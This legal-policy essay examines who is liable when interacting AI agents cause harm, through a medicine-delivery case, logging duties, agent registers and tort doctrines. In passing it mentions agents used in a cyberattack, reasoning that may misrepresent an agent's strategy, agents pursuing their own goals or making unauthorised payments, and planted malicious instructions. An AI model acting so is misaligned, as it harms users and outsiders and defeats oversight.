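The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

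An agent that orders medicines or plans courier routes probably falls outside both groups. Even where the duties apply, they cover each system separately and do not require different companies' logs to be compatible. Six months is also short compared with the three years victims have to bring a claim under EU product liability law.

In the United States, a pending Senate bill, S. 5051, would require companies that offer shopping agents and similar services to consumers to keep auditable records in real time. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not determine who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The bill also wouldn't help much with the medicine case, where businesses deployed all three agents.

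The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues addresses agents from different organisations directly, though it is guidance and not law. For agents under one organisation's control, it recommends logging the whole chain of actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context. Reid and colleagues describe this as mandatory under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. When several organisations are involved, they add three controls:

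1. A shared identity system lets any participant check who stands behind an agent.
2. A shared log reveals tampering. AIUC-1 discusses such a log for different parties within one organisation, and Reid and colleagues extend the idea to several organisations.
3. Each participant signs the record of what its own agents did.

These controls depend on an agreement. The clinic, pharmacy and courier firm could write them into their contracts, or an ordering platform could require them. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no common rules, and then nobody is responsible for running a shared log.

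Even with better records, investigators cannot always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues conclude that when a harm arises from the interaction between agents and no step was decisive, it can only be attributed to all the participating agents together. A perfect log would show how the medicine spoiled, but the companies could still argue about which of them should have prevented it.

### The case for compulsory logging

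Srinivasan argued in June 2026 that the law should require a record of every handoff between agents, because voluntary standards are not enough. Courts already have rules for several wrongdoers who cause one harm, but they cannot divide the fault without evidence of what the agents passed to one another, and most multi-agent systems do not keep that evidence. Each record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She believes that much of the technology is already available and that what is missing is a legal duty to use it. The records would also need agent identifiers, which are verifiable labels that link a running agent to the company behind it.

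Yao also wants courts to treat the log as their main evidence, because it shows where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao would make keeping such a log part of the developer's duty of care.

Srinivasan's rule might not solve the medicine case. A record of the handoff would show the note reaching the courier firm, but not its disappearance inside the courier's own system. A logging duty should therefore also cover the input that the receiving agent used.

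Privacy is a serious objection to a shared log. An order for medicine reveals a patient's treatment, and the log could expose that treatment to companies that need only an address and a storage temperature. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the messages in their own systems and putting only hashes in the shared log. Someone could still identify a short, predictable message by hashing all the likely ones, so the software should add a secret random value to each message before hashing it. An investigator would then see the messages only by agreement or under a court order.

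Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an agent's instructions and reasoning can reveal how its builder made it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning and removed some details about the main model. But METR's staff had seen unredacted transcripts. A court can similarly let an independent expert read the full log and report only what matters to the case.

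Storing transcripts costs far less than analyzing them. A transcript of five million tokens, the word fragments that models process, takes up roughly 20 megabytes. Storing about 1,300 of them would take 26 gigabytes and cost less than a dollar a month at common cloud prices. METR's analysis used about $300 worth of model access per transcript, but companies would pay for an analysis like that only after something had gone wrong.

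Another objection is that a log records messages and actions but not the reasons for them. Some agents write out their reasoning, but Reid and colleagues caution that it may not match the strategy an agent actually follows. This matters less for liability than it might seem. Once a court knows that the note never reached the courier's agent, it can decide whether company C or the courier firm should have made sure that it did, without knowing the agent's reasons for acting as it did.

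These objections justify limiting who can read a log, but they are weak reasons not to keep one. The burden of logging is harder to justify for trivial tasks such as booking a restaurant table. A duty to keep logs only for transactions that could injure someone or commit a large sum would still cover the medicine case.

### Missing and destroyed records

By the time a patient's lawyer asks for the logs, the companies may have deleted them. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when an electronic record that a party should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no stronger than necessary to make up for it. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable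 to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to keep the evidence from its opponent.

Suppose the courier firm deletes its logs after 30 days. If it first hears of the patient's injury on day 45, it probably hasn't broken any duty to preserve them. If the patient's lawyer wrote to the firm on day 20 and it let the automatic deletion continue, a judge could order a remedy. The pharmacy's log could replace the courier firm's copy of entry 3, but nobody else has entry 4. As soon as anyone suspects that the medicine had spoiled, the lawyer should therefore ask all the businesses to preserve their records.

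English courts have long drawn inferences against a party that withholds evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who failed to return its stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Rule 37(e) covers lost information, so it would not help the patient if the courier's system never recorded its agent's input. English law can help even when a record was never made. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its crew worked in. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty leaves the claimant without evidence, the court may find the facts against the defendant. If companies had a legal duty to log handoffs, a patient might be able to use the same argument against a company that kept no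 log.

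## Tracing each agent to a company

Even a complete log of the medicine order may list only software, which the patient cannot sue, so someone has to connect each agent to a person or company. An investigator can start from an agent identifier, the verifiable label that Srinivasan's handoff records would need. An agent registry, kept by a public or private body, links identifiers or agent providers to people or companies that can be held legally responsible.

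The patient can probably find three of the businesses without either, because the clinic arranged the treatment, the pharmacy's name is on the label, and the courier firm's name is on the parcel. Builders A, B and C and the model developers are harder to find. If an orchestrating agent had used the open internet to pick the courier's agent, the patient might also not know the courier firm.

### From an identifier to a defendant

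Suppose the pharmacy's log contains an identifier for the courier's agent. The investigator would then take five steps:

1. **Read the identifier.** It should point to the particular running agent that accepted the order.
2. **Check that it is genuine.** Anyone can copy a label, so the courier's agent should have signed its acceptance with a secret key. The investigator checks the signature against the public key that belongs to the identifier.
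3. **Find the entry as it stood on the day.** The courier firm may have changed suppliers since, so whoever keeps the entries has to keep the old ones too.
4. **Find the legal party.** A good entry names the courier firm as deployer and C as builder, with an address where a lawyer can deliver court papers. If the names are confidential, the investigator asks whoever holds them, with a court order if necessary.
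5. **Follow the supply chain.** C's contracts or technical documents should reveal which developer supplied the model.

Tracing the agents produces a list of companies to question, but no evidence that any of them was careless. In the medicine case, a flawless register would identify every business involved without showing which of them should have protected the cold-storage note. A car's number plate has the same limit because it identifies only the registered owner, who may have driven well or not been in the car.

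### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides attribution among three tools. One is identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link does not have to be public. Ordinary logins already do some of this, since a bank knows whose account an agent is using, but the researchers found no comparable system for dealings between agents.

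In the medicine case, binding would have tied each agent to its deployer. It could also have tied the agent to its builder, or to an insurer that had accepted responsibility for some of its actions.

Certification attaches claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval or how it handles sensitive data. Other parties must be able to check each claim, and the certifier must be able to withdraw it. Certification might also have prevented the injury. If a certificate had stated that the courier's agent acts only on structured fields, the pharmacy's agent could have picked another courier or asked a person to call. But someone would have had to realise in advance that this limitation mattered. A general certificate of reliability would not have helped, because all three agents had passed their tests.

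Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, which has its own history, tools and memory. The ID can also carry the agent's certificates and the identities bound to it. An ID would have distinguished the copy that held the parcel from the courier firm's other copies. If it also recorded the software version, the investigator would know whether B had updated the pharmacy's agent since the order. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they can change and several users can share one. A login token, which software uses to access a service, works only with that service, so it cannot link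 an agent's dealings with several companies.

### Who keeps the entries

A public body could keep the list, private firms could issue certificates, or agents could carry credentials that need no central list.

| | Public register | Private certification | Decentralised credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who vouches** | A public body, which may rely on what the company declares | A certifier, often paid by the company it certifies | Any issuer that the recipient trusts, such as a regulator or an auditor |
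| **What it discloses** | The provider's name, contact details and registration status | The certified claims and the certifier's name | The credentials that the holder presents |
| **To whom** | Anyone, unless some fields are confidential | Anyone dealing with the agent | The party that asks for them |
| **How revocation works** | The public body removes the provider or marks its entry as inactive | The certifier withdraws the certificate and publishes the change | The issuer records the revocation in a shared database |

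*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the least familiar design, the decentralised one. An agent's owner generates a public and a private key and derives an identifier from the public key, without asking a registrar. An issuer then signs a credential, for instance one stating that a named company controls the agent. A recipient checks the issuer's signature and consults a shared database, usually a blockchain, to see whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

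Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents, because people can copy and retire them at machine speed on platforms that do not trust one another. Their framework adds a fingerprint of the model, a check on the agent's behaviour over time, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. The first two should expose someone who registers one model and secretly runs another.

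For an injured patient, the main weakness is that anyone can create such an identifier without giving a name. It proves that the same key signed two messages, but not who holds the key. The patient's lawyer still depends on an issuer that checked the company's identity and kept a record, which is much of what a registrar does. A public register is simpler for the lawyer to use because searching it doesn't require the company's cooperation, but a specialist certifier may know far more about what the agent can do. A bill now before the US Senate would combine the two approaches.

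### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

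The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give users of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, manage their content and change their account settings on the same terms as if they did so themselves. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Users would need an easy way to cancel the appointment. The introduced bill may differ from the draft in places.

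The platform would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it gave its own agent a connection, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent one. It could set security standards and charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. If it rejected an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why to the agent's provider and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The provider would have a short period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC.

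Under the draft, providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used these interfaces. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) calls this a registry for trusted AI agents, but an entry would identify only the company, not the copy of the agent that acted. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, and it or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

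A certified agent would be presumed to have complied with its duties under the Act unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that was owned by a single provider or platform, or that earned most of its revenue from one. This rule guards against dependence on one client, but a certifier with many clients can still gain business by being lenient. The FTC could also strike off providers that broke the rules.

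Agents would have to protect users' data, act with ordinary care and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. They would also have to keep real-time records and show them to users on request. These duties do little for anyone else. The draft bill gives an injured third party no right to see the records, and it lets the user have them deleted. The FTC would enforce the bill, which creates no right for victims to sue.

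The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would have 180 days to identify open technical standards or write model ones. The standards would cover credentials that limit what an agent may do, ways to check its identity and registration, immediate cancellation, and auditable records. They would supply much of what an investigator needs for the first four steps, at least on large consumer platforms. The three agents in the medicine case deal directly with one another and would probably not have to register.

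The bill leaves open when an agent's actions legally bind its user and who bears any loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The register would identify the agent's provider, but the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider could still disagree about who should pay. The draft bill would, however, create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

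Ellen Goodman, a law professor, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted, and that investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome among several interacting agents to the one responsible. This objection applies more to using the records to assign fault than to the register itself, which needs only a reliable link between an agent and a company. She is also concerned that decisions about who may register could become political, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

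### Foreign developers and NIST's standards

If company C were based abroad, the patient's lawyer might know its name but have nowhere in the United States to deliver court papers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that addresses this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a foreign developer would have to appoint a representative to accept court papers before offering an AI system in the country. The Attorney General would publish a register of these representatives and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one.

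The register would help only a lawyer who already knew which developer to look for, so agent identifiers would still be needed. Under the bill, if a court had no power over the developer, or the developer was insolvent, the deployer could be held liable in its place and then seek the money back. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley went further and promoted a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

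NIST is working on the technical side of tracing agents through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards can cover agents. In later NIST posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out principles for designing one. Galluzzo was due to discuss the next steps at a conference on 10 November.

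None of this binds companies, though Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing rules. The project also focuses on agents within businesses, which is an easier problem than the medicine case because one business can issue all its own identifiers, while the clinic, pharmacy and courier firm would have to recognise one another's. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even the US government has no common system across its agencies for identifying AI agents.

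### Objections to identifiers and registers

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere can also track its user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Leaked activity records could also help attackers pick valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the websites that those targets' agents visit. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. But the intermediary's database would attract thieves, and a government could later widen the grounds for access. These privacy concerns are strongest for agents that serve private individuals, since a business such as a pharmacy or a courier firm already trades under its own name and loses little if its agent does too.

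Small builders may find registration a burden. Under Warner's draft, even someone who runs an agent only for personal use counts as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register before connecting a home-made shopping agent to a large platform's interface. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, argues instead that guaranteed access would let startups compete with the biggest technology companies. Giving a name and address should cost little. Certification is likely to cost more, and because it brings a presumption of compliance, companies that can afford it would gain an advantage. A law could require basic registration from every provider and reserve certification for agents that handle, say, medicines or large payments.

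Some agents will never be registered, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released it for others to run, and build an agent without telling anybody. The practical response is to check agents where they try to do business. The draft would let platforms refuse agents from unregistered providers, and Chan and colleagues suggest that other businesses could demand an ID before dealing with an agent. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not cover an agent that controls a user's browser and appears to be the user. Tests for telling people from software are often unreliable, so a fraudster could avoid registering by having an agent pose as a person. In the medicine case, by contrast, a pharmacy could refuse to hand parcels to an unidentified courier.

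Someone could also steal a registered company's credentials, or the company could lend them out. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting login tokens from attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that the guidance covers how organisations issue, check and revoke tokens. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from theft, but they don't stop a company from lending them. An investigator should therefore treat a valid signature as a reason to question the company that holds the key. If the courier firm says someone stole its key, its access records and the time it reported the theft should help test that claim.

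Nobody can register every sub-agent in advance, because an agent can create them partway through a task and each may exist for only a few seconds. Chan and colleagues propose using IDs to link each sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it. For example, the courier's agent could sign a short-lived credential that states a route-planning sub-agent's task, limits and parent identifier. An investigator who found the sub-agent's signature on the decision to hold the parcel could then trace the decision to the courier firm.

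The chain is harder to maintain when the helper belongs to another company. Warner's draft would let an agent pass a user's authority to another company's AI system only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second system would owe the same duties as the first. This would leave an investigator a clear trail. But if "specific" means a separate approval for each helper, an orchestrating agent would have to stop and ask before using an unfamiliar agent during a task, and users would lose much of the convenience of delegating.

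## Finding fault or defect when every agent met its specification

Once the investigator has identified the companies, each builder can argue that its agent did what the specification required. This is useful evidence, but the builder wrote the specification, and a court decides for itself how careful the builder should have been. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

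The patient's lawyer therefore looks for fault in what people at A, B and C did before the order: the designs they chose, the tests they ran and what they told their customers.

### Negligence

A negligence claim depends partly on whether the builder should have foreseen the harm. Yao discusses other scholars' suggestion that AI failures can be foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted a particular one. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it helps a court divide fault among several parties. In the medicine case, any of the builders could have foreseen that an instruction might get lost between two companies' software. B had the most specific reason to worry about cold storage, because its agent could switch a patient to a product that needed it.

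Research also changes what a builder should foresee. In Paliskara's 2026 experiments, requests often reached an agent without entering its working context. A builder that releases an agent after those experiments will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a note to go unread.

B can reply that it was entitled to rely on the courier. Under California's standard jury instructions, people may expect others to use reasonable care unless they know or should know that the others will not. But a sender using the A2A standard cannot see what the receiving agent does with a message. B knew its agent would not see whether anyone acted on its warnings, which is a reason to ask for an acknowledgement.

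US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

Suppose making the courier's agent confirm the storage temperature costs two cents per order. If one order in 5 million would otherwise cause a $600,000 injury, the expected loss is 12 cents per order, and B was careless to leave out the check. If the rate is one in 100 million, the expected loss is 0.6 cents, and checking every order costs more than it saves. But B could have limited the check to substitutions that change how the product must be stored. If those make up one order in 1,000, the check costs an average of 0.002 cents per order, and leaving it out was careless at either rate.

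The same reasoning applies to C, whose customer carries medicines and will eventually receive an instruction in a note. However, according to the log, the note disappeared while the courier's system was preparing the agent's input. The claim against C is strong if C supplied that part of the system, but if the courier firm wrote it, the firm is the better target. The claim against A is the weakest, because the clinic's agent ordered a product that did not need to stay cold, and standard delivery had always been fast enough.

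A builder cannot test its agent with every other agent it might meet, but it can test with a few deliberately unhelpful ones, such as a courier agent that ignores notes and uses all the time it has. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that Congress create a duty to test for emergent capabilities, including agentic behaviour. To apply to the medicine case, that duty would also have to include testing what happens when another company's agent receives the messages.

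Even good testing misses some failures. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, by the lawyer Donald Hawthorne, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. If A, B, C and their customers had all been careful, the patient could not recover in negligence and would need to show that a product was defective.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

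US courts have started to treat some AI software as a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. That decision concerned a consumer app from one company, and a court could view business software differently, especially if the builder runs it as a service.

Under a widely used American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Each stricter agent that saved the medicine in the replacement test is a candidate for that alternative, but the patient's lawyer would still have to show that the agent was practical and affordable. California law helps claimants more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have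 to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

| Builder | Possible safer design | Possible warning to customers | Builder's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ask the pharmacy to confirm storage needs before choosing a delivery method | The agent does not reconsider delivery after a substitution | The medicine the clinic ordered did not need to stay cold |
| B | Require the courier's agent to acknowledge storage needs before the parcel leaves | Some couriers' software does not read notes | The note was accurate, and the order had no temperature field |
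| C | Read notes, or refuse orders that contain them | The agent acts only on structured fields | The courier's system removed the note before the agent could read it |

A warning is often cheaper than a redesign, but it has to reach someone who can act on it. If C warns the courier firm in the manual that the agent ignores notes, the pharmacy still doesn't know. C could put the limitation on the agent card, but this would help only if B's agent could interpret it and choose another courier.

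A warning to a deployer may also protect the builder. As Yao explains, a drug manufacturer can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. C could similarly argue that a clear warning to the courier firm was enough, which would shift attention to the firm's decision to accept medicines anyway.

### When nobody assembled the system

Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in an integration that made the finished product defective and caused the harm. The rule exists because a company selling a general-purpose valve or chip cannot become an expert in everything its customers make.

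The doctrine fits a developer that supplies B with a model. B is the assembler because it chose the model, wrote the agent's instructions and decided how the agent would record storage needs. A template state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, would instead treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. The patient would still need to show that the model was defective, and nothing in the medicine case suggests that it was.

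The doctrine is much harder to apply to A, B and C. Each can describe its agent as a sound component, but nobody sold the patient or the clinic a finished ordering and delivery system. The pharmacy is the closest to an assembler because its agent passed the order to the courier. If an orchestrating agent had selected both businesses during the task, its deployer would be a better candidate, although the deployer would not have seen the combination before it ran. A court could treat the decision to let the agent choose partners freely as the relevant design choice, since otherwise all the builders could blame an assembler that does not exist.

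The California Supreme Court considered a related problem in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which a sailor's family sued companies whose pumps and valves the navy had used with other manufacturers' asbestos parts. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products".

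The patient could argue that B did exactly that, because B designed its agent to find other companies' agents and connect to them without human help. B would reply that giving a product a general ability to connect is different from helping to design a particular combination. Both arguments are plausible, but the patient's is stronger when the builder wrote the message format or recommended the partner than when the agents connected by chance through a public standard.

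*Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a US Supreme Court decision in maritime law, suggests a duty to warn. The duty applies where a product requires an additional part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and the manufacturer has no reason to think users will realise the danger. The pharmacy's agent cannot complete a delivery without a courier, so it may meet the first condition. The danger is harder to prove, since nearly all of the agent's deliveries are safe.

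### Whose agent was it?

An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. This rule is awkward to apply to software because an AI system has no legal duties to breach. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal likewise refused to treat the airline's chatbot as responsible for its own statements, and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

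A court could still use vicarious liability as an analogy by asking whether a human employee would have been negligent in the agent's place. A dispatcher who held the parcel because they never received the note would not have been careless, but a pharmacy worker might have been if they wrote "Keep at 2–8 °C" and sent the order without checking that the courier could comply. The court would therefore arrive at the same two weaknesses, the missing acknowledgement and the system that removed the note.

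It also points mainly to the deployers, because the clinic, the pharmacy and the courier firm gave the agents their authority. The log shows that all three agents stayed within that authority, so none of the deployers can easily deny responsibility for what its agent did.

If C instead runs the routing agent itself and sells the courier firm a service, C resembles an independent contractor. A business is usually not liable for its contractor's negligence, so the patient would have to sue C directly. For the same reason, the pharmacy is probably not liable for the courier firm's negligence, though it could be liable for choosing an unsuitable courier.

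### California's AB 316

AB 316, the statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers users as well as developers, so it would apply to the three builders and their customers if California law governed the medicine case. C could not then escape liability by saying its agent decided on its own to hold the parcel.

The statute removes an excuse but does not create a new ground for liability. The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about foreseeability, causation and the fault of others. B cannot blame its own agent's autonomy, but it can argue that C should have built the courier's agent to read notes. C can reply that B should not have relied on a note.

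Showing that C's agent made the decisive choice also does not prove that C was at fault. If B and C each persuade the court that their own conduct was reasonable, the patient has nobody to collect from under AB 316. Yao points out that the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

### Scholarly proposals

Yao wants courts to use the log to classify the step that caused the harm by how it relates to what the human asked for. If the person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product rules apply. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user is then generally not responsible for means they neither controlled nor knowingly approved, and liability can fall on the company that gave the agent too much freedom. In the Davos case, asking for meetings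 would not authorise a five-figure sponsorship, though the man could share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

Yao applies the old rule about an employee on a "frolic" to an agent that abandons the user's goal for one of its own. Under that rule, an employer is not liable if a driver leaves a delivery route for a day at the beach and has an accident there. Yao would hold the agent's developer strictly liable instead of the user, because the developer built a system that could depart from the user's plan without checking.

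Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require four features:

- The agent asks for confirmation before any high-risk action, including one that is irreversible or affects outsiders.
- It shows its sources and how certain it is when people may rely on its advice.
- It checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps records that reveal tampering. Missing or inadequate records can count as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof.

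The standard is practical because a court can check whether a feature exists without judging how well an AI model reasons. It could also have prevented the injury if the pharmacy's agent had treated the substitution as affecting an outsider and asked the clinic. But many business decisions affect outsiders, and people who are constantly asked for confirmation may approve requests without reading them. Yao acknowledges this danger and that the standard has not been tested against actual court decisions.

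The framework is also designed around one human and one AI system. In the medicine case, every agent followed its user's plan, and the harm came from the combination of the three plans. The contractor analogy is also weak because nobody can sue an agent, whereas the law can excuse the person who hires a contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang address systems with several agents more directly. They would have courts examine three features of an AI system without making it a legal person. How it pursues goals would be evidence of intent, how it makes predictions would be evidence of foresight, and its safeguards would be evidence of how much care people took. A diagram of the links between people, companies and agents would then help the court trace and divide responsibility.

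In the medicine case, this approach would show that the pharmacy's agent recognised the need for cold storage but had no safeguard to ensure that anyone acted on it. It would also show where the courier's system lost the note. This would organise the evidence well, but a diagram cannot determine how much weight each link deserves. The paper's opening example is also easier than the medicine case. A user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates helpers that copy protected material. Every link leads back to one user and one original agent, whereas A, B and C built their agents independently. Using an agent's goals as evidence of intent is also risky, since training can produce goals that no person chose.

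In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs adjustments, not an overhaul. He compares the difficulty of proving that AI caused a harm with medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants because manufacturers are liable for such defects however careful they were, and claimants don't need to propose a safer design.

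Courts have adapted negligence and product liability to many new technologies, which supports Herbosch's confidence. But in the medicine case, even if a court knew exactly what happened from a complete log, it would still have to decide which company should have made the agents compatible. That problem does not depend on bad training data or on a model that nobody can explain. Ordinary negligence can make B or C liable for carelessness, but it provides no compensation if each builder took reasonable care and no product was defective.

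### When the only loss is money

The economic loss rule bars most negligence claims for purely financial harm, meaning loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The rule exists partly because a single accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and partly because businesses can often protect themselves by contract. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let businesses recover income they had lost when a large gas leak drove residents out of the area.

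In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a cable and stopped the power to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for four more batches it was unable to process during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

In a variant of the medicine case, nobody is hurt and nothing spoils. The clinic is running a paid research study and needs the medicine by noon on Tuesday. The pharmacy's agent puts this time in the note, but the structured delivery deadline is still Wednesday. The courier's agent holds the parcel, the medicine arrives intact on Tuesday at 16:10, and the clinic loses a $600,000 fee from the study's sponsor.

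The agents interacted in the same way, but most of the claims are no longer available. The clinic can sue the pharmacy if the pharmacy promised delivery by noon, and it can sue A if their software contract covers the problem. It has no contract with B, C or the courier firm, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat a negligence claim against them. Strict product liability would not help either, because it generally covers only injury and damage to other property.

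There are exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor that had finished renovations late, although the contractor's agreement was with the airport's owner. The work was on the restaurant's premises, and the harm from a delay was easy to foresee. The clinic could make a similar argument against the courier firm because the delivery was for the clinic's benefit. The argument would be weaker against B and C, which supply software to many customers and may never have heard of the clinic.

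A claim for negligent misrepresentation can also cover financial loss. If the courier's agent had replied that it accepted all the delivery instructions but had not read the note, the courier firm might be liable to a business that reasonably relied on the reply. An acknowledgement would improve safety, and the risk of liability would give the recipient of the instructions a reason to make sure the acknowledgement was true.

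Physical damage could restore the wider claim. If the medicine had spoiled while the clinic owned it, the clinic could claim for its property and for losses that followed from the damage. If the pharmacy still owned it, the clinic's claim would be weaker. In *The Aliakmon* (1986), the House of Lords refused a negligence claim by a buyer that bore the risk of damage to a cargo but did not yet own it. The contract term on when ownership passes could matter more than anything the agents did. Many agents only buy, sell, book and pay, so the economic loss rule is likely to affect a large share of disputes involving them.

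### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil is among the best-known supporters of strict liability for AI, under which an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports his warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

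The economic argument is that a negligence rule gives a company little reason to do more than a court is likely to demand. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions and to withdraw an agent whose risks exceed its benefits. The argument applies well to interaction harms, because courts may not know which tests a careful builder would run, and the builders are better placed to find out.

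The Future of Life Institute (2026) gives another reason, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. Its model bill on strict liability would cover only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so it would not help the patient. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing law is flexible enough to handle new situations but still encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

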